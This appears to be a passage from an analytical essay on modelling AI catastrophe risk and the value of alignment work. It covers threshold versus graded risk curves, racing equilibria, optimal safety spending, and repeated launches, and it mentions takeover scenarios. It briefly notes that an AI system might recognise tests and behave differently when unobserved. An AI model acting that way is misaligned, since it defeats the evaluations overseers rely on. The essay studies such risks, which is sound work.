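He describes two ways to estimate the rate. A bottom-up estimate starts from how much the risk falls in a year and extrapolates. A top-down estimate starts from how long the whole problem would take and works backwards. He treats a fall of one point a year and a solution in 50 years as equivalent, which is true if the risk falls in a straight line but not if it falls exponentially. If the first year of work lowers a 50 percent risk by one point, it removes 2 percent of the risk, and at that rate the risk takes about 300 years to reach 1 in 1,000, his mark for "solved". If instead the risk reaches 1 in 1,000 in 50 years, the first year must remove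 nearly 6 points, and the fiftieth about a hundredth of a point.

McAleese defends the straight line by arguing that even uneven progress has a linear average. That is true of any path between two points, but a person deciding whether to delay needs to know how much the next year of work would lower the risk, and an average over 50 years doesn't show that. His comparison of a year's alignment progress with a year's exposure to other dangers gives the same result every year if risk falls linearly, but if it falls exponentially, the case for waiting weakens as the risk falls.

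Unlike the threshold A, McAleese's 1 in 1,000 is a cutoff he chose. A system with a risk of 1.1 in 1,000 is almost as safe as one with 0.9 in 1,000. On his straight line, the choice of cutoff hardly matters, because the risk reaches 1 in 100 after 49 years and 1 in 1,000 less than a year later. On the exponential curve that reaches 1 in 1,000 in year 50, the risk passes 1 in 100 after about 31 years and 1 in 10,000 only after about 68. How long it takes to "solve" alignment on that curve depends largely on how much risk people will accept.

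### Trading safety for speed

Safety can also be modeled as a level that a developer chooses, rather than a stock that accumulates over time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for total safety. Each also has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so adding safety slows a team as much as losing the same amount of capability. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level and equals 1 − s, so it falls linearly as that level rises.

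A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The result is easiest to follow when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Consider a team that shaves a small amount, ε, off its safety:

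- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × se/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n.

Teams go on shaving until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

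The result depends on the slope. A team can always give up a little more safety for a little more speed, and each small sacrifice looks worthwhile until the balance above is reached. Suppose instead that a system were safe whenever s was at least some known amount, A, and certain to cause a disaster below it. Teams would drop any precautions beyond A, since those would cost speed and protect nobody. But if its rivals stayed at A, no team would gain by going lower, because it would win more often only to cause a disaster. The race would stop at A with no disaster, however many teams took part. (A worse equilibrium can exist too. If all the other teams have abandoned precautions, and the range of capabilities is smaller than A, a careful team cannot win and has nothing to lose by joining them.)

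Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which they call surprising, also depends on safety being a level. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. Averaged over the possible leads, this knowledge raises the risk for two teams with μ = 1 from 50 to 67 percent. If safety were instead a known step at A, all the teams could learn one another's capabilities and still stay at A.

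The shape of the risk curve matters less than the fact that risk falls gradually as safety rises, but it does change the numbers. If the risk fell exponentially, from 100 percent with no precautions to 1 percent at s = 1, two teams that knew nobody's capability would take only about half as many precautions as before, with s at 0.26. They would still face a lower risk, about 30 percent, because the first precautions reduce risk the most on that curve and the teams would still take those.

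### How much to spend

If more safety work always lowers the risk, people need a reason to stop paying for it. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supplied one by comparing the value of the lives saved with the value of the consumption people give up. In his model a single danger arrives at the end of a period, and everyone spends x on reducing it in the meantime. The chance of extinction is

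δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, N is the number of people and α is how effective the money is. The first term is a floor, because some of the risk remains however much people spend. The second is an exponential curve.

The baseline in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* has a 1 percent risk without spending, and the danger arrives in 10 years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The curve is the same as in the running example, except that it depends on money instead of research and has a floor, the half of the risk that can't be removed. The baseline values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in US regulation, and gives no weight to future generations. According to Danial Lashkari's *Discussion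 of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, people should keep spending until one more dollar each lowers their own chance of dying by only 1 in 10 million.

Jones calculates that the best amount is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves 0.67 percent. The figure moves a good deal with the settings:

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
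|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A future population the size of today's also counts | 29.5 |

As safety spending becomes more effective, the optimal amount first rises and then falls. Little spending is worthwhile if it barely reduces risk, but if it is very effective, a smaller budget removes most of the removable risk and further spending adds little.

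Jones also ran 10 million simulations with settings drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs where it was best to spend nothing fell to about 13 percent.

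All of those runs use an exponential curve, so they vary its steepness but not the shape of the curve. With Jones's other baseline settings unchanged, a straight line on which spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk would raise the best amount to spend to 20 percent of GDP, enough to remove all of that risk. A power law through the same halfway point would lower the best amount to about 12 percent. If the removable risk vanished all at once when spending reached a threshold, the best amount would be exactly that threshold if it were no more than about 38 percent of GDP, and zero if it were higher.

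The results where optimal spending is zero depend even more on the shape of the curve. Jones finds that people should spend nothing when the first dollar isn't worth spending, which happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Checking the first dollar is enough on an exponential curve because the curve is steepest at the start, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, later dollars are worth even less. On a curve with a threshold, the first dollar achieves nothing by itself, even when a large programme would be well worth its cost.

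The March 2025 version, at least, also appears to contain an accounting error. Jones calculates the reduction in risk from ten years of spending but seems to subtract only one year's lost consumption. In the baseline, spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. GDP per head is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it costs roughly $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. Jones does spread the cost over time in his introduction, where he converts a willingness to pay of more than a year's GDP into 5 to 10 percent of income a year. If the model included the cost of all ten years, the first dollar would return about 42 cents in the baseline, and the best amount to spend would be zero. With an initial risk of 5 percent, the lower of the two survey medians he cites, the best amount would be about 8 percent of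 GDP. Heavy spending would therefore still be justified at the risk levels many AI researchers report, but probably not at his cautious 1 percent.

When risk has a floor that safety work cannot lower, further work is worth very little once most of the removable risk is gone, even though the remaining danger may still be large. Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety. They also conclude that a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk of extinction cannot be brought to zero. Jones, by contrast, takes its development as given.

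In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) doubts that governments will spend anything like the amounts Jones calculates. To test this, she looks at defence against asteroids, where the United States has paid for a successful attempt to change an asteroid's course. She guesses that about $3 billion halved the risk of a collision devastating to the country, cutting it by about 1 in 80,000 over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest. The calculation assumes constant returns, which is a linear risk curve, and she notes that worse returns would raise the implied value. She also points out that people know much better how to deflect an asteroid than how to make AI safe.

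Lashkari questions whether people can choose their spending on safety separately from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. Jones's model fixes the time available to prepare, but varying it shows roughly how much a slower pace might lower the risk. With five years to prepare, the best policy leaves a risk of 0.78 percent. With ten years it leaves 0.67 percent, and with twenty, 0.62 percent, at a lower yearly cost.

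## How doubt about a threshold produces a smooth risk curve

People making decisions about safety work don't know the required amount, A. In the earlier table, A was 80, 101, 105, 150 or 160 units, and the recommended choice was different in each row. A funder who expects a stock of 100 units doesn't know which row applies. Suppose she thinks all five values are equally likely. With 100 units, people avoid catastrophe only if A is 80, so the chance of success is 20 percent. One more unit also covers 101 and raises the chance to 40 percent. A one-year delay also covers 105 and raises it to 60 percent, and a five-year delay also covers 150 and raises it to 80 percent.

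In each possible world, safety is still all or nothing. But the probability of safety she has to act on rises in steps as the stock grows, and if she thinks A might take any of thousands of values, the steps become too small to notice.

For the general rule, let F(S) be the probability that A is S or less. (This F has nothing to do with the capability level that earlier formulas called F.) People avoid catastrophe if A is no larger than the stock, so

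R(S) = 1 − F(S)

marginal value = F(S + 1) − F(S) ≈ f(S)

where f is the probability density of A. When units are small, f(S) is the probability that the threshold lies between S and S + 1. A unit of safety work is therefore worth the chance that it turns out to be the decisive one. If crossing A cuts the risk by only 80 percentage points, as on the softer step mentioned earlier, a unit is worth 0.8 × f(S).

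Conversely, any graded curve that falls from 100 percent towards zero can be read as doubt about where a hidden threshold lies. The straight line 1 − S/200 comes from treating every A between 0 and 200 as equally likely. The exponential curve comes from assuming that the next unit of work has the same 0.7 percent chance of being enough, however much has already proved insufficient. The power law comes from giving a lot of weight to very large values of A. A floor under the curve, like the one in Jones's spending model, corresponds to a chance that no amount of work is enough.

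For a single launch on a fixed date, the funder needs only the risk curve. She doesn't have to determine whether it comes from a hidden threshold or a truly gradual change in risk, although the difference matters when people face the same danger repeatedly.

Cotton-Barratt derives his logarithmic rule by giving each problem a difficulty D, which corresponds to A, and letting uncertainty about D smooth the curve. He has in mind one-off problems, such as research questions, that have no set of similar finished tasks to compare them with. Breaking such a problem into parts may not help to estimate D, since one part may account for nearly all the difficulty. He also acknowledges that a fixed D is a simplification, because resources differ in quality and researchers can be lucky.

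### The running example with an unknown threshold

A convenient way to describe doubt about A is the lognormal distribution, a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale. It has a median, m, and a width, σ. With σ = 1, about two thirds of the probability lies between m/2.7 and 2.7m. The chance of success is

F(S) = Φ(ln(S/m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution found in statistics tables. As before, researchers add 10 units a year and have 100 when dangerous AI arrives. The last three columns give the percentage points of success that extra work would add.

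| Median of A | Chance of success at 100 | One more unit | One year's delay | Five years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.9% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.40 | 3.8 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.03 | 0.30 | 1.8 |

Extra work is worth most when the stock is close to the amount people think they need. Someone who thinks alignment takes a tenth of the current stock gains little from another year because the work is probably already sufficient, and someone who thinks it takes ten times the stock gains little because the work would probably still fall short. Over longer delays, each year adds more than the one before if the median is 1,000 (0.30 points in the first year and 0.43 in the fifth), but less if the median is 10.

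A width (σ) of 1 is a confident assumption, because it puts up to 75 percent of the probability within a single factor of ten. By Cotton-Barratt's test, someone who doesn't know a problem's order of magnitude should put no more than about 30 percent in any factor of ten, which for a lognormal distribution requires a σ of about 3. A year's delay is then worth 1.3 points with a median of 100, and a little under 1 point with a median of either 10 or 1,000. Which median is right should therefore matter a great deal to people who think they know the difficulty fairly well, but very little to people who don't know its order of magnitude. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a related point about comparing causes. Calling one problem 100 times more tractable than another implies that the first is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic,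 or that nobody has a feasible plan for the second.

The median matters even more if people would recognise success when they had it, because they could then rule out every value of A they had already passed. On the middle row of the table, someone who had watched researchers do 100 units of work without success would give the next year a 7.6 percent chance of finishing the job, rather than 3.8 percent. On the row with a median of 10, the chance would rise from 0.24 to about 23 percent, although someone whose forecast had missed by that much might reasonably change the forecast instead. People disagree about whether anyone would recognise a solution to alignment before using it on a dangerous system. If nobody would, the figures in the table stand.

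Some versions of the problem may have no solution. In the comments on the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt says that if a problem has probability p of being solvable, work on it is worth p times what it would be worth if the problem were certainly solvable. A 20 percent chance that nobody can align a superintelligence would reduce the middle row's value for a year's delay from 3.8 points to 3.0.

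### Whether early or middle work counts most

The exponential curve from the running example and the lognormal curve with a median of 100 both give a 50 percent risk at 100 units, so comparing them is fair. Each cell gives the risk, then how many percentage points one more unit would remove.

| Safety stock | Exponential | Lognormal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93%; 0.65 | 99%; 0.28 |
| 37 | 77%; 0.54 | 84%; 0.66 |
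| 100 | 50%; 0.35 | 50%; 0.40 |
| 300 | 12.5%; 0.09 | 13.6%; 0.07 |

Unlike the exponential curve, the lognormal curve doesn't start steeply. The first units barely reduce the risk, because under those beliefs a tiny stock is very unlikely to be enough. The reduction from each additional unit is largest at a stock of 37, where the risk is still 84 percent, and shrinks after that.

When a young field has done 10 units of work, someone who believes in the exponential curve values the next unit more than twice as highly as someone who believes in the lognormal curve. But low returns at that point are not a reason for the second person to stop, because the field has to do the early units to reach the steep part of the curve. Only someone sure that work would end soon after 10 units would have reason to give up.

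Cotton-Barratt mentions a case in which the curve starts even flatter. A problem may have one part of unknown difficulty and a routine part known to take, say, 1,000 units of work. The problem then can't be solved with less than 1,000 units in total, however easy the unknown part turns out to be. Alignment may be like this if a safe launch needs a large, predictable amount of testing after researchers have found the right method.

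### The logistic curve and log-odds

Writers on alignment more often use a different S-shaped curve, the logistic:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(B + αE)))

Here p is the chance of success, E is the effort people add, B describes how good the prospects are without that effort, and α describes how much each unit of effort helps. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3 to 1. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) is B + αE, so each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the starting odds.

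The same factor changes the probability by very different amounts. Tripling the odds raises a chance of 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, a chance of 50 percent to 75 percent, and a chance of 99 percent to 99.7 percent. In general

marginal value = α × p(1 − p)

which is greatest when p is one half and about 25 times smaller when p is 1 percent or 99 percent. This formula is also the density of a bell-shaped distribution, so a logistic curve is another way to describe doubt about a threshold.

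Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the idea in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One character has invested in a company that builds trading drones, and the company has hardly thought about security. She asks an expert, Coral, for advice, arguing that raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. Coral answers that the odds against the project are more like 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, a chance that still rounds to 0.0 percent. A project that started at 15 percent might reach 30 or 80 percent with help. The drone company would need more than seven successive fivefold improvements to reach 10 percent.

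Yudkowsky later proposed measuring progress towards surviving AI in log-odds, where each doubling of the odds is one bit. Moving from a one-in-a-million chance to an even chance takes about 20 bits. The first bit raises the probability by 0.0001 percentage points and the last by about 17, but reaching an even chance takes all of them. Log-odds are therefore a good measure of work, since they include early progress that barely changes the percentage. They are a poor guide to choosing between problems, because a project that adds one bit to an even chance prevents far more expected harm than one that adds three bits to a one-in-a-million chance.

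### Where different people place humanity on the curve

Yudkowsky places humanity near the bottom of the curve. He wrote in mid-2022 that practically all of the difficulty of alignment lies in getting from near-certain extinction to anything better, and that people who managed this could probably push the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. The logistic curve has this property, since raising the chance of survival from one in a million to one half takes 13.8 units of log-odds, and raising it from there to 95 percent takes another 2.9, about a fifth as much. Yudkowsky thinks we are so low because researchers must get alignment right the first time they run a system able to kill everyone, using methods they could test only on weaker systems.

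If Yudkowsky is right, ordinary amounts of extra research lower the risk by almost no percentage points, but a great deal of extra time could lower it a lot. Consistent with this view, his institute, MIRI, said in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, places humanity near the middle, where every small improvement in research, security or regulation helps. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thinks AI trained mostly on human text may pick up human concepts, such as doing what a supervisor intends, and that fairly ordinary precautions, such as using AI systems to look for faults in each other, might be enough with some luck.

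Karnofsky considers three objections to this hopeful picture: AI might outgrow its supervisors too fast, human-level AI might be hard to build without dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might win against many aligned ones. He rates each as less than 50 percent likely. These ratings support his optimism less than they seem to, because if the objections were independent and each 49 percent likely, there would be only a 13 percent chance that all three are wrong. Some of his optimism also rested on how little reinforcement learning developers then used, and he guessed correctly that this would change for the worse.

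Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, tries to estimate how much work alignment will take by comparing it with other problems. He starts from a diagram by Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, that arranges possible difficulties from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) to impossible. Using estimates prepared by chatbots, he puts making steam engines safe at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and all rocketry up to the end of Apollo at 3.3 to 3.7 million. He puts AI safety so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle figure of about 10,000.

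Dearnaley then asks how far the other fields had come after the same amount of work. By his lowest count, alignment has had as much work as steam safety had by around 1870, when engineers already had safety valves and much of thermodynamics, and as much as rocketry had by 1945, when Germany had the V-2. By his highest count, it has had as much as rocketry had by 1954, when few people were discussing crewed flights. Alignment looks to him less advanced than steam safety was at the same stage and more advanced than rocketry was, so he concludes that it probably needs an amount of work between the two. His gut feeling is that the field is about 10 percent done, or 20 percent leaving out routine work that AI could soon take over. He is fairly sure it is not 40 percent done.

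The chatbots' estimates differed by large factors, and Dearnaley combined the lowest and highest to be safe. Person-years are also a doubtful unit if some of the work has to be done in sequence, as Soares believes. Dearnaley concedes that the comparison would fail if alignment needed a conceptual breakthrough that most current work doesn't bring closer. In that case, much of the 10,000 person-years would add nothing to the safety stock.

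Still, the estimate shows how doubt about a threshold affects a practical decision. Dearnaley calculates that at its present growth of about 20 percent a year, the field will have done 2.5 times as much work in five years as it has now. At 50 percent, it would have done four times as much. Since the field has done 10,000 person-years so far, those totals are 25,000 and 40,000. If it is exactly 10 percent done, A is 100,000, and if it is 20 percent done, A is 50,000. Both totals are below either value of A, so faster growth alone would change nothing within the five years.

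Suppose instead that A could be anywhere between the lower estimate for steam safety, 15,000, and about 3.5 million for Apollo. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling within such a range as equally likely to contain the answer, which gives

chance of success = ln(S/x)/ln(y/x)

where x and y are the ends of the range. The chance is then about 9 percent with the present growth and 18 percent with the faster growth. Hiring and training people more quickly would be worth 9 percentage points of survival, even though the single best guess implies that it would be worth nothing.

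### Beliefs with two peaks

One curve on Olah's diagram shows the spread of opinion at Anthropic, with its main peak between the steam engine and Apollo and a second near "impossible". Someone whose beliefs have two peaks might reason that most of the probability lies at difficulty levels where extra work can't matter.

*Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, makes this argument about a different question, whether a civilisation that survives goes on to have a very good future. It opens with a campaigner who gives a city bill an even chance of passing. If the council members are undecided, lobbying them could tip the vote. If the members will follow a decision the mayor has already made, and the campaigner doesn't know what it is, the campaigner still gives the bill an even chance, but lobbying is nearly useless.

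The paper treats p as the objective chance of success, meaning the share of futures that would go well if history ran many times from almost the same starting point. People are uncertain about p. If a unit of effort always shifts the log-odds by α, the expected gain is

α × [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)]

where p̄ is the average of the possible values of p and Var(p) is their variance, which measures how spread out they are. Someone certain that p is 50 percent gets 0.25α from a unit of effort. Someone who thinks p is either 1 percent or 99 percent, with equal credence, also expects success half the time but gets only about 0.01α. Uncertainty about p always lowers the expected gain in this model, and never raises it.

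Using rough guesses about the long-run future, Forethought finds that this effect cuts the value of working on it by about 60 percent. The same model gives a smaller reduction for survival, partly because people have more evidence about it. Nuclear near misses, for example, suggest that survival was never guaranteed. Forethought is cautious about these figures because nobody has measured α, which may differ enormously from one problem to another. The paper's lead writer is struck by how small the penalties are, even for beliefs that look almost completely polarised.

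The formula gives the wrong answer when applied directly to a hard threshold. Once A and the stock at the deadline are fixed, the objective chance of success is 0 or 1. The variance then equals p̄(1 − p̄), and the formula gives an expected gain of zero, whereas the density f(S) shows that a unit of work has real value. The formula fails because no finite shift in log-odds can change a probability of 0 or 1, while a unit of work that takes the stock past A changes that probability from 0 to 1. Forethought notes that its formula requires α to be independent of p, and a threshold breaks that condition.

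Part of the argument survives the change of model. Extra work is worth less when the threshold is unlikely to lie just above the present stock. A funder who expects a stock of 100, and gives equal credence to the first table's very easy case (median 10) and very hard case (median 1,000), puts the chance of success at 50 percent. So does someone who believes in the middle case. But a year's delay raises the funder's estimate by only 0.27 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points for the other person, a gain 14 times as large.

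Modest credence in the middle case restores much of the value of a year's work. If she gives a third of her credence to each case, a year is worth 1.4 points, and nearly nine tenths of that comes from the middle case. So a person who calls alignment either easy or hopeless should check how much probability she still gives to the cases in between. One reader of the *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* forum post thought the real possibilities were "lumpier" than the model allows. If so, the value of work would vary sharply as the stock grew, and an average over the whole range would be a poor guide to the value of the next unit.

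This calculation gives most of the planning weight to worlds where effort can matter, which looks close to wishful thinking. Forethought recommends a version of it. When success needs several things to go well, people working on one of them should act as if they were optimistic about the others, because their work helps only if the others succeed. Yudkowsky warns against a similar habit, because he thinks people who assume one convenient improbability tend to assume more, until they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. The two positions are compatible if the funder leaves the probabilities unchanged. She should count a middle case with a 10 percent chance as adding only a tenth of 3.8 points to the value of a year.

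Two-peaked beliefs also reduce the value of small efforts far more than that of large ones. Suppose a very long delay, or a much larger field, raised the stock of safety work from 100 units to 1,000. The funder who believes in the middle case would estimate that the chance of success rose from 50 to 99 percent, while the one split between easy and very hard would estimate a rise from 50 to 75 percent. The second funder's gain is about half as large as the first's, rather than a fourteenth. She has little reason to care about a few extra months but good reason to support anything that would multiply the total amount of safety work.

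## Where the two kinds of model still give different advice

The risk curve is enough for deciding about a single launch whose date does not depend on safety work. In practice, developers launch one system after another, funders choose between reliable projects and long shots, and safety work affects whether anyone launches. In each of these situations, two people who agree about today's risk can still disagree about what to do.

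### Ten launches instead of one

Suppose developers launch ten systems, and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the dangers are independent, so that every launch is a fresh roll of the dice, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40 percent

Now suppose instead that the developers use one method to make all ten systems safe, and there is a 5 percent chance that the method doesn't work. If it doesn't, the first launch ends in catastrophe, and if it does, all ten launches are safe. The total risk is 5 percent however many systems they launch.

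Doubt about a single fixed threshold works like the doubtful method, because one unknown fact, whether S has reached A, decides all ten launches. Cancelling five of them would not reduce the total risk, and reducing the doubt by one point would reduce the total by only one point. In a graded model where luck plays a part at every launch and the dangers are independent, a 5 percent risk per launch gives a total risk of 40 percent over ten launches. Making only five launches cuts the total to 23 percent. Safety work reduces the risk at every launch, so lowering the risk per launch from 5 to 4 percent lowers the ten-launch total by 6.6 points.

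Engineers who certify aircraft software face the same question, because one program may control tens of millions of flights. The computer scientists Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the chance of getting through n uses without a failure as

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

where p is the chance that the software has no dangerous faults and q is the chance that faulty software fails on any one use. Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so the chance of a clean record never falls below p. This can make a claim of faultlessness easier to support than a claim about failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, take a system that will face 10,000 independent uses in its lifetime. To be 90 percent sure that it never fails, an assessor must either show that it fails no more than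 once in 100,000 uses or be 90 percent sure that it has no faults.

If launches replace uses, the formula covers both kinds of AI model and mixtures of the two. The risk at the first launch is 5 percent in every row of this table.

| Chance the method is unsound | Risk per launch if unsound | Total risk, 10 launches | Total risk, 100 launches | Risk of the tenth launch after nine safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
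| 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% | 50% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 5% |

The top row is the hard threshold and the bottom row is fully independent risk. Someone who reports only a 5 percent risk for the next launch could mean any of the rows.

Shared weaknesses make catastrophe less likely over a series of launches but more likely when several safeguards protect one system, because a catastrophe needs only one launch to go wrong but every safeguard to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a system protected by ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail together, the total chance of failure is 10 percent, the same as with one technique.

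### What a safe launch proves

In the top row of the table, one safe launch proves that the method works, so the other nine carry no risk, while in the bottom row it proves nothing. People who wrongly assume the top row applies will therefore relax much too early. Strigini and Povyakalo make this point about software. An assessor who expects faulty software to fail at once seems pessimistic beforehand, but is certain after a single successful test that the software has no faults.

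Their remedy is to assume whichever value of q makes the record least reassuring. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a safety system in a car model has no faults, and the whole fleet then drives for a year without a failure. With that value of q, the chance of another year without a failure is above 80 percent. If the assessor starts out 90 percent confident, it is above 95 percent. Over longer periods, the chance of no failure falls back towards the original 50 or 90 percent, because one year's record is weak evidence about the next thirty.

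Rushby and colleagues hypothesize that aviation regulators already reason this way, and they propose experiments to test the idea. Flight tests before certification might amount to only 1,000 flights, while Airbus A320 aircraft had made over 62 million by 2014. But at first regulators only need confidence in a small fleet for, say, six months. Six months without a failure then supports a larger fleet for the next six. The same reasoning applies to a staged release of an AI system, as long as each stage poses the same problem as the last.

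Strigini and Povyakalo allow a claim of faultlessness to follow a product into a new use only if the range of demands and the required responses are unchanged. The inference fails for AI because a stronger system faces new demands. If the safety a system needs also rises with its capability, as in Carlsmith's model of a moving frontier, a safe launch shows only that the requirement for that system could be met.

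Suppose the unknown threshold follows the bell curve with σ = 1, and the field has about five times the safety work it thinks the first system is likely to need. The risk of launching that system is then 5 percent. Suppose also that each later system needs twice as much safety work, relative to the stock, as the one before. After one safe launch, the risk of the next is 13 percent, and after two it is 27 percent. Each safe launch is evidence that the next will be safe, but the rising requirement outweighs that evidence. The total risk over the three launches is 40 percent, the same as for ten independent launches at 5 percent. If the stock grew as fast as the requirement, a safe first launch would mean that the later ones were safe too.

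A clean record can also mislead when the system never changes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model an assessor who suspects that test results are not independent. In one of their examples, the assessor is initially 75 percent confident that the software fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and wants to know whether it fails no more than once in 10,000. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's justified confidence rises for a while and then falls, because a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that failures are going undetected.

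If the software may be completely free of faults, confidence levels off instead of collapsing. For an assessor who initially gives a 70 percent chance that the software is faultless and a 10 percent chance that every test is giving the same answer, it stops rising at about 88 percent, however many tests the software passes. After that, only a different kind of evidence can help. Salako and Zhao even find cases in which a few isolated failures leave an assessor more confident than none would, because they are evidence against the suspicion that the tests cannot tell good software from bad. For AI, the equivalent suspicion is that a system behaves well in the situations its developers try, perhaps because it recognises them as tests, but would behave differently elsewhere.

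### Sure gains and long shots

The shape of the risk curve also affects which research to fund. Suppose alignment is known to require 120 units, the stock will be 100 at the deadline, and a funder can pay for one of two projects. The first will certainly add 10 units. The second has a 20 percent chance of adding 30 and otherwise adds nothing. The second project adds only 6 units on average, but it raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The first does not raise it at all, because 110 units is still too few.

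The reliable project is better on the graded curve R = 2^(−S/100). It lowers the risk by 3.3 points, the same as a year's delay, while the long shot lowers it by 9.4 points if it works, or 1.9 points on average. Returns diminish along this curve, so tripling a gain in S less than triples the reduction in risk, and a funder who accepts the curve never has a reason to pay extra for a gamble.

When the funder doesn't know where A lies, the reliable project is enough if A is within the next 10 units, and the long shot has a one-in-five chance of being enough if A is within the next 30. The long shot is therefore better only if less than a fifth of the probability in those 30 units lies in the first 10. If every value in the range is equally likely, a third lies there, and the funder should choose the reliable project. To justify high-variance research, the funder needs some confidence that modest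 progress won't be enough, as well as a belief in a threshold.

People who think the field is far short of the threshold have the most reason to favour long shots. Suppose one project is certain to add 10 units and another has a 20 percent chance of adding 50, so their average gains are the same. With a stock of 100 units and the earlier bell curve (σ = 1) centred on 1,000, the long shot raises the chance of reaching the threshold by 0.37 percentage points and the sure gain raises it by 0.30. With the curve centred on 100, the sure gain is better, by 3.8 points to 3.1. Yudkowsky's view of where humanity stands therefore supports long shots more than Karnofsky's does.

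Even when an unknown threshold and a graded risk have exactly the same curve, only the threshold leaves the funder something to find out. Suppose the threshold A is either 110 or 130, with equal odds. The reliable project then gives a 50 percent chance of survival and the long shot 20 percent, so she would choose the reliable one. If a cheaper study could first reveal A, she would pay for the reliable project when A was 110 and the long shot when it was 130, and the chance of survival would rise to 60 percent. With a graded risk that fell from 100 percent at 100 units to 50 percent at 110 and zero at 130, the two projects would have the same chances of survival as before, but no study could improve her choice.

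The preference for long shots also weakens when many people are funding research. Two reliable projects together close a known gap of 20 units. Ten long shots would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success if they are independent ideas, but only a 20 percent chance if they are versions of one idea that succeed or fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* similarly argues that safeguards are disproportionately valuable if they don't fail in the same ways as the others.

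A threshold is a reason for caution once the stock has passed it. Suppose A is 80, the stock is 100, and a proposed project has an even chance of adding 100 units or removing 30, for instance because it speeds up AI development. On average, the project adds 35 units. On the graded curve it lowers the risk by about 7 percentage points, but under the known threshold it reduces the chance of safety from 100% to 50%.

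### Systems that look safe enough to launch

Safety work may also make a launch more likely, and an essay on the EA Forum argues against some safety research for this reason. The essay distinguishes between what an AI system can do and how well people can get what they want from it. Safety research improves people's control almost by definition, but it may also extend what systems can do, since an AI that learns human values may first need a good understanding of human psychology.

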